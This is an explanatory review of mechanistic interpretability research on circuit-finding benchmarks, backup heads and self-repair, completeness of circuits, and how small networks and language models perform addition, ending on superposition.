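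Changing the metric alone can reorder the methods. *MIB* also reports the area under the faithfulness curve, called the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. CPR rewards circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, whereas CMD penalises them. For Qwen on indirect object identification, exact edge patching ranks ninth by CMD and third by CPR, while EAP with swapped activations ranks fourth by CMD and last by CPR, slightly below random. Part of this difference comes from how *MIB* builds the circuits. It keeps the edges with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

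Small testbeds also hide differences in how much compute and memory the methods need. Exact patching would have taken over a week on the larger models, and UGS needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single GPU. The methods that ran on Llama 8B were therefore all approximations that need less compute. Kimi K3 has about 350 times as many parameters as Llama 8B, so any claim about which method would find the best circuits in a frontier model is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

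### Newer entries

Three teams entered eight new circuit-finding methods in a 2025 competition based on *MIB*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the original methods. One team averaged the edge scores of three EAP variants and a mask method. On indirect object identification, this gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Qwen, against 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another team recalculated the EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its circuits had some of the lowest CMD scores, although on simple multiple-choice questions with Llama its CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

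A third entry scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On indirect object identification, its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen, a gap similar to that for exact edge patching. Researchers have developed many circuit methods on GPT-2 small, which may itself be a poor guide to other language models.

Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric. None of the entries has an InterpBench score, so these improvements add no evidence about transfer from known circuits.

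### Tests on a larger model and on a known mechanism

The largest model in this line of work is a much older one, Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They could not have studied this in the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which picked the right letter about a quarter of the time, no better than chance. The largest version was right 68% of the time.

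Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. The researchers first multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix to measure how much it directly raised the correct letter's logit. Forty-five components supplied 80% of the total positive effect, and patching in all 45 outputs from another prompt recovered most of the performance on that prompt's answer. Some of these components were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Patching components one at a time gave less consistent results, possibly because of self-repair.

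The explanation of what the heads compute held up less well. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss of performance, and guessed that these dimensions encoded "the nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should also have worked when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, but they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The techniques for locating components worked at 70 billion parameters, but the study did not compare search algorithms and had no known circuit to score them against.

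*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, applies a more recent technique to a mechanism in GPT-2 small that Hanna and colleagues described in 2023. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain MLP neurons raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones. Circuit tracing trains a sparse replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, and then maps how its features influence one another on a given prompt.

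Goodfire found transcoder features that promoted larger numbers, but the results were less tidy than the original ones. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones and was active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

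Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts, which may explain some of the clutter. Hanna and colleagues' analysis was not a planted ground truth, so the even-number feature could be an artefact of the transcoder or a part of GPT-2's computation that they missed.

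## Components that take over when others are removed

ACDC, edge patching and most related methods give a component a misleading score if other components make up for its loss. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in GPT-2 small, which kept answering correctly after they removed the heads that wrote the answer.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of their circuit into seven classes. In the example with Mary and John, the heads work as follows:

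| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this information to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
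| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take on the name movers' job if those are gone |

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output with a technique it named path patching. Like edge patching, path patching swaps a head's output only along the direct routes to a chosen target, so the other heads' outputs do not change. The three name movers had the largest positive influence on the output, and the S-inhibition heads had the largest on the name movers' queries.

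Several heads performed each function in the circuit, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. They then ran path patching again on the ablated model and picked the eight heads that now influenced the output most. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The other four were more varied, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

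In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same handover on new prompts. Removing the name movers reduced the preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

### Measuring self-repair

Let y(z, m) be the logit of the correct answer when a component outputs z and the rest of the model outputs m. Ablation changes z to z′, and the rest of the model responds by changing m to m′. Then

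direct effect = y(z′, m) − y(z, m)

total effect = y(z′, m′) − y(z, m)

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

A component's direct effect is its effect when everything else stays fixed. It is easy to calculate because each component's output adds a definite amount to the correct logit. Ordinary ablation instead measures the total effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. The direct effect of ablation is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6, so self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, which means later parts of the model restored 70% of the loss. In an ablation study, another head that adds only 0.8 but has no backup would look more important than this one.

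In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found a restoration of about 70% at the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, which they called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less when an attention layer that had promoted that choice was ablated.

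The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so its backups must have some other cause.

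In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary pretraining text rather than one kind of prompt. They tested models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on up to a million tokens per model. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which it had its largest direct effect. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

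Part of the repair came from layer normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller scale S′, and all the remaining contributions grow. If nothing else responds, the change in the correct logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

For example, if the logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation alone restores more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

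Individual neurons in the last MLP layer also contributed. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the strongest such neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda don't report the neurons' overall share, because small changes to the experiment could have altered it considerably.

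### Faithful but incomplete circuits

Suppose two heads can each copy "Mary" and either one is enough. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a method that tests each head in the intact model gives both a score of zero. ACDC leaves the first head ablated while it tests the second, so it discards the first and keeps the second. The resulting circuit does the task perfectly but omits half of the mechanism.

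Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such pairs as OR gates. They argue that mask methods and greedy searches like ACDC recover only part of an OR gate, and that gradient estimates like edge attribution patching miss it altogether.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test is meant to catch this. Let F(C) be the average preference for the right name when only the components in C are active, and let M be the full model. For every set K of components in the circuit, the gap

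|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let C contain only the second head, and let K be that head. Without K, the circuit can no longer do the task, but the full model still can, because it has the first head.

The same thing happened with real circuits. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, which was 0.46 away. But when they removed the same random sets of heads from the smaller circuit and the model, the two behaved quite differently. The 26-head circuit passed that test but failed a harder one, which searched for the set of heads whose removal produced the largest gap between circuit and model. That gap was 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

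A testbed without backup components cannot reveal these mistakes. InterpBench's strictness loss removes redundancy during training, so a high score on InterpBench is not evidence that a method can find backup components.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) measured how far compiled models differ from language models in this respect. It compared two ways of testing a head using an ordinary prompt and a prompt with three unrelated names. Noising is an interchange intervention that runs the model on the ordinary prompt but gives the head its value from the other prompt. Denoising runs the model on the other prompt but gives the head its value from the ordinary one. Both measure how much the head's ordinary value helps, and they agree if the head's contribution does not depend on the rest of the model. The difference between the two measurements is called the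 interaction.

The interaction was zero, to within rounding error, in 99 of the 129 compiled Tracr programs tested. In GPT-2 small, one name mover ranked first among the heads when its effect was measured by denoising (2.575 logits) but twelfth when it was measured by noising (0.294 logits). Most circuit-finding methods use noising. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. It rose to 0.92 in GPT-2 small when the second prompt only swapped the two names, so the disagreement between the measures also depends on the choice of prompts.

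Small trained networks can be redundant too. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found that in transformers that reverse or sort sequences, ablating a group of early components together did 14 times the damage expected from ablating each one separately. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports the Hydra effect in toy models. Researchers could use such networks to test whether a method copes with redundancy, but they would first have to work out which components back each other up.

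### Ways of finding the missing components

The obvious remedy is to ablate components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Fully testing the 26-head circuit for completeness would require checking about 67 million subsets of its heads.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this cost by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They remove that set, then score every other head by

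effect of ablating it with the set removed − effect of ablating it with the set present

This takes only two extra runs per head on each prompt. With the three name movers as the starting set, the score recovered the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best method that tested only the intact model reached 0.67. Adding the eight top-scoring heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

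The method depends on a good starting set. When Gong and colleagues started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. They also tested the method on the induction circuits of eight other models, for which they had no list of known backups. The heads it selected completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

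Another remedy is to measure path-specific effects, which count only the influence that travels through the component itself. Denoising does this for a single head. It ranked the four backups that resemble name movers between 4th and 12th, whereas noising ranked them between 15th and 128th. But denoising missed heads that matter only in combination with others. It ranked only one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name in the top 26, whereas noising ranked all nine there. Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search and combine the results. This increases the computation by only a constant factor, but the method misclassifies some connections unless the two searches are equally strict.

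Even the best-studied backups are still in dispute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups resembling name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they look more like weaker name movers than backups. Other heads did take over, including one whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. These results are hard to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' high AUROC for the full list of eight backups, though the two teams measured a head's effect differently.

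Joint ablation can also have a smaller effect when it removes more heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the circuit, the model's preference for the right name fell by 4.75 logits, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. With only the circuit ablated, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name.

### Whether the repair is an artefact

Some apparent repair may just be erratic behaviour in a state the model never normally enters. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection to their own results, with normalisation as the main example. Zeroing one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been helping and only normalisation came after it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation scale fixed, or using path patching. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions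 on neural networks* (2025) found that three popular kinds of intervention besides ablation, including ones that use sparse autoencoders, also moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Some of the repair remains even with these precautions. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation scale, the AUROC for finding backups rose from 0.94 to 0.98. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

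Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, accept that the effect is real but deny that anything takes over. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They varied these neurons gradually between their values on a true statement and on its false counterpart, keeping each within its natural range. Of 81 neurons and similar small units that could respond, 68 changed their contribution roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

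These 52 counterweights were already active in the intact model. Weakening the signal made them oppose it less, which looks like repair in an ablation study. If that is the usual mechanism, ablation still understates a component's importance, but there may be no hidden backup component to add to the circuit. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. Their evidence comes mainly from one task, although seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit were also counterweights.

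Their analysis also explains why different ablations disagree. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false version, so the neutral value is 4. The false statement puts the activation 1 below neutral, but zeroing the neuron puts it 4 below, which gives a "false" signal four times as strong. Zeroing the neuron on the false statement would therefore strengthen the correct answer.

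### Repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured repair on the name task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the name to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model restored slightly more than was removed. In the largest, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not restored.

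Much of the difference came from heads that suppress the likely answer, as GPT-2's negative name movers do. These heads lowered the preference for the right name by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so weakening their suppression could raise that preference much more in the smallest model.

The 12-billion-parameter model still had backups. In a second experiment, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues removed 0.85 logits of direct contribution, and the preference for the right name fell by 0.58. When they stopped selected backup heads from responding, it fell by 0.88. Covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. On this task, a single ablation is less misleading in the larger model, but there are many more backup heads to find. OPT models also repaired less as they grew. Kimi K3 is more than 200 times the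 size of the largest Pythia model, so either trend could change before models reach frontier size.

GPT-2 may also be unrepresentative in its architecture or training. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. The reversal was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It happens without any ablation and gets stronger when the previous layer writes more. Ablating a layer in one of these five families should therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. Researchers would not see this effect in GPT-2 small.

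## Addition in small networks and in language models

Addition is one of the best-studied tests of whether interpretability findings transfer. Researchers have worked out how some small networks trained on addition get their answers, and have then looked for the same mechanism in language models.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. It memorised those pairs first, and got almost all of the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

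The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle. Counting past 112 leads back to the start of the circle, so adding two angles is the same as adding two numbers modulo 113. The network stores only cosines and sines, however, so it has to get from those of a and b to those of a+b. Two identities from trigonometry do this:

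cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers compute these products. The last step gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a+b modulo 113.

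The same steps work on a twelve-hour dial, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network would start with angles of 270 and 150 degrees:

| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |

The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 on the dial. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

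With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are much closer together, so at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5, and the numbers just above and below it get about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a single frequency closely. The map from neurons to logits used almost exactly ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.

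The ablations gave stronger evidence, and few explanations of any neural network have passed such strict tests. The network's loss, which measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the right answers, was 0.00000024. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the MLP's output, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those ten, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that guessing would give. Keeping only the five key frequencies in the logits reduced the loss by 70%. The parts of the network outside the proposed algorithm were therefore noise that slightly worsened its predictions.

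### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and showed that very similar networks can add in another way. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, and in one of them they fixed the attention so that every position always got the same weight. Attention normally lets a network multiply, because it weights information from one number by an amount that can depend on the other. Fixing the attention makes the products in the clock's identities harder to compute.

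This network still placed the numbers on circles, but it then took the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On the twelve-hour dial, 1+1, 8+6 and 9+5 all make 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line between 1 and 7. Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza because the lines divide the disc into slices. To work out which slice a midpoint is in, the network needs only absolute values, which its neurons can easily build. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t turns half the sum back into the whole sum, and the score becomes

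|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b, which makes the pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the dial, 10+4 also makes 2, but the midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre, where all the lines cross. The network compensates by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. With one circle it got 32.8% of answers right, and with three it got 91.4%.

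When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who tried only the clock formula could therefore have found a fairly good fit and named the wrong algorithm. Comparing accuracy would not have helped, because the clock and pizza networks both answered every question correctly.

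As Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged their numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out which algorithms those networks used.

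The clock is therefore the ground truth only for particular trained networks, and researchers have to establish the ground truth again for each new one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these solutions are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Even if so, a method that describes circuits still has to account for the differences between them.

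### A dispute about permutations

Addition modulo 113 defines a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups and proposed that all the networks use a generalised clock.

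In their account, the network looks up a matrix ρ(a) for each element a. Multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) gives ρ(ab), the matrix for a and b combined. The network does this multiplication and then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's score.

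Chughtai and colleagues studied one network trained on permutations of five objects in detail. Two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variance in its logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) for the larger set raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not raise it. Across 50 training runs, the networks learned different sets of matrices. The researchers concluded that the general algorithm recurs but that which circuits each network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

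Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. In their account, neurons check simple facts about where objects end up. For example, a neuron might check whether the combined reordering moves the first object to fifth place. This happens exactly when the first reordering moves the object to some place i and the second moves whatever is in place i to fifth place. The first reordering contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron, depending on where it puts the object. The second contributes the negative of the number for the place whose object it moves to fifth. The two contributions add up to zero only if the places match. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of object and place, and together they identify the answer.

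If, as this account holds, only cancellation matters, reversing the signs of both contributions should do no harm, while reversing only one should ruin the network's accuracy. Stander and colleagues found accuracies of 100% and 0%, respectively, across 128 networks. They also replaced the neurons' activation function, which turns negative inputs into zero, with the absolute value, which should make zero easier to distinguish from other values. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

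Most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared facts of this kind produces scores that correlate with the traces, so the logits would look similar either way. But the teams disagree about whether the neurons multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues reported recovering the matrices from the neurons almost exactly, while Stander and colleagues found no sign of the multiplication except in the trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1. The interventions favour Stander and colleagues' account, but it is surprising that the teams disagree about a network with one hidden layer and a task whose mathematics is completely understood.

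A mechanism can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Earlier analyses of networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime found that they used all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was because the researchers used the Fourier transform for addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵ = 5. When researchers order the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to use a clock.

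### Rules of thumb in language models

Ordinary addition differs from these tasks because the numbers have digits and the sums do not wrap around. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary addition handled the digits in parallel and used different algorithms for different digit positions.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in four language models: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced activations with ones from other prompts. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When they mean-ablated everything outside this circuit, the model kept 96% of its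 performance, measured by the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit.

That figure shows where the computation happens. To find out how it works, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of the neurons there. Many had recognisable activation patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others were active when the first number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder after division by a particular number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many weak rules each raise the logits of some answers and the correct answer gets the highest total.

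Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it covered by 29 points on average, from 95%, and reduced accuracy less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several of the rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that did not apply, including in the 70-billion-parameter model. The neurons clearly matter, but the list of rules is less certain because Nikankin and colleagues drew it up by looking at the patterns, and counted a neuron as following a rule if its overlap with the rule was above 60%.

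### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion for GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right and Llama got 98%.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for different numbers showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. They also added a straight line for a number's size. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so they called the whole representation a generalised helix. Its nine components are the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods.

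To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, researchers ran it on one sum and replaced the activation for the first number with the helix for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new correct answer 86% as much as inserting the real activation did. A polynomial with nine terms raised it only 37% as much. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

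They then argued that the models use the clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a+b, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 would have 6 at 216 degrees and 9 at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5, the last digit of 95.

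The explanation is weaker at the level of individual neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a+b. Replacing the real values with these descriptions preserved about 75% of the performance. They could not find the step that combines the two helices into one, and they only suppose that it uses the clock algorithm's trigonometric identities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a+b had less influence than in the other two models.

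### 36 + 59 in Claude

In 2025 Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller commercial models, computes 36 + 59. The tracing showed two parallel paths. In the first, features for the rough size of the two numbers led to features for sums in the right range. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to features for sums ending in 5. Combining the range with the last digit gives 95.

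Anthropic's features resemble Nikankin and colleagues' rules, but Anthropic's trace also shows how some rules feed into others. Anthropic's researchers checked their traces by suppressing or boosting groups of features and seeing whether later features and the output changed as predicted. This test is coarse and doesn't measure the overall share of the behaviour explained, so its results can't be compared directly with the other studies' figures.

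Because two-digit addition has few possible inputs, Anthropic could plot each feature's activity for every pair of numbers. The plots revealed mistakes the researchers had made when judging features only from example texts, such as taking a feature for "6 + 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". Researchers cannot check most language model features against every possible input, so similar mistakes elsewhere would be harder to notice.

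### Whether the accounts are compatible

Nikankin and colleagues say that language models do not use a general algorithm for addition, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they do. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference in models cannot explain the disagreement.

The two accounts may differ largely because Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vectors that carry numbers through the network, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that read those vectors. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 would seem to follow a rule about even numbers, and one that reads the circle with period 10 would seem to follow a rule about last digits. A neuron that combines the line with the circle of period 100 could respond to a range of numbers. Anthropic's two paths are also consistent with this explanation, since a helix encodes both a number's rough size and its last digit.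 Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part, but not all, of the mechanism.

The accounts conflict about the middle step. If the MLPs apply the trigonometric identities, one operation works for every pair of numbers. If they use something like a table of digit pairs, the model has to learn each entry separately and can get some wrong and others right. Kantamneni and Tegmark failed to isolate this step, and they allow that a model may combine the clock with other methods. Their figure of 75% for the neurons does not establish which method the MLPs use, because the clock formula also explained about 75% in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, although that figure was a share of variance rather than performance. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

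### What carried over from the small networks

The periodic representations in Nanda and colleagues' network led researchers to look for circles in language models, and they found them. The periods differ, however. Training on addition modulo 113 produces frequencies such as 14 and 35, which can vary between runs, whereas the periods in language models are 2, 5, 10 and 100, which reflect decimal notation.

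A language model may not use the same method as a small network, even on the same task. Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14 and turning 14 into February. The small networks would suggest a circle with twelve positions instead, because the task is addition modulo 12. Llama represents these numbers with periodic features and seems to use the same addition mechanism for several tasks, whereas a network trained only on months would have no ordinary addition to reuse. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) likewise describes Llama as using base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

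No single complete algorithm for addition transferred from small networks to language models. In the modulo-113 network, the proposed mechanism explained nearly all of the behaviour, and removing the rest of the computation improved performance. In language models, each explanation leaves out a considerable part of the behaviour or a crucial step.

Recovering the clock therefore shows only that a new interpretability method can find a sparse, periodic mechanism that performs almost all of the computation. The method might still miss a mixture of mechanisms or give no sign that its explanation is incomplete. Zhong and colleagues' networks could provide a harder test, because a method would have to distinguish clocks from pizzas, even though both give perfect answers, and avoid identifying either one in networks that use neither.

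Applying any of these accounts to frontier models is also a large extrapolation. The evidence for the helix comes from models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and the evidence for heuristics goes up to 70 billion. All of these open models read a two-digit number as a single token. Both teams warn that models that read numbers digit by digit, as Gemma 2 9B does, may work differently because they must first combine the digits.

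## Superposition and other features of large models that testbeds lack

The modulo-113 network needed only ten directions to produce its answers, and a Tracr model gives every variable its own direction. Unlike these models, language models probably have to fit many overlapping features into a small space, and a method that works on separate features can fail on overlapping ones. The severity of this problem depends on how much features overlap in language models, a question that several research groups reopened in 2026.

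### When overlap pays

The standard account of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x lists the features, h is the squeezed vector, each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features.

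Without the ReLU, or when features are always active, the network keeps the m most important features at right angles to each other and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it stores extra features in overlapping directions as features become rarer.

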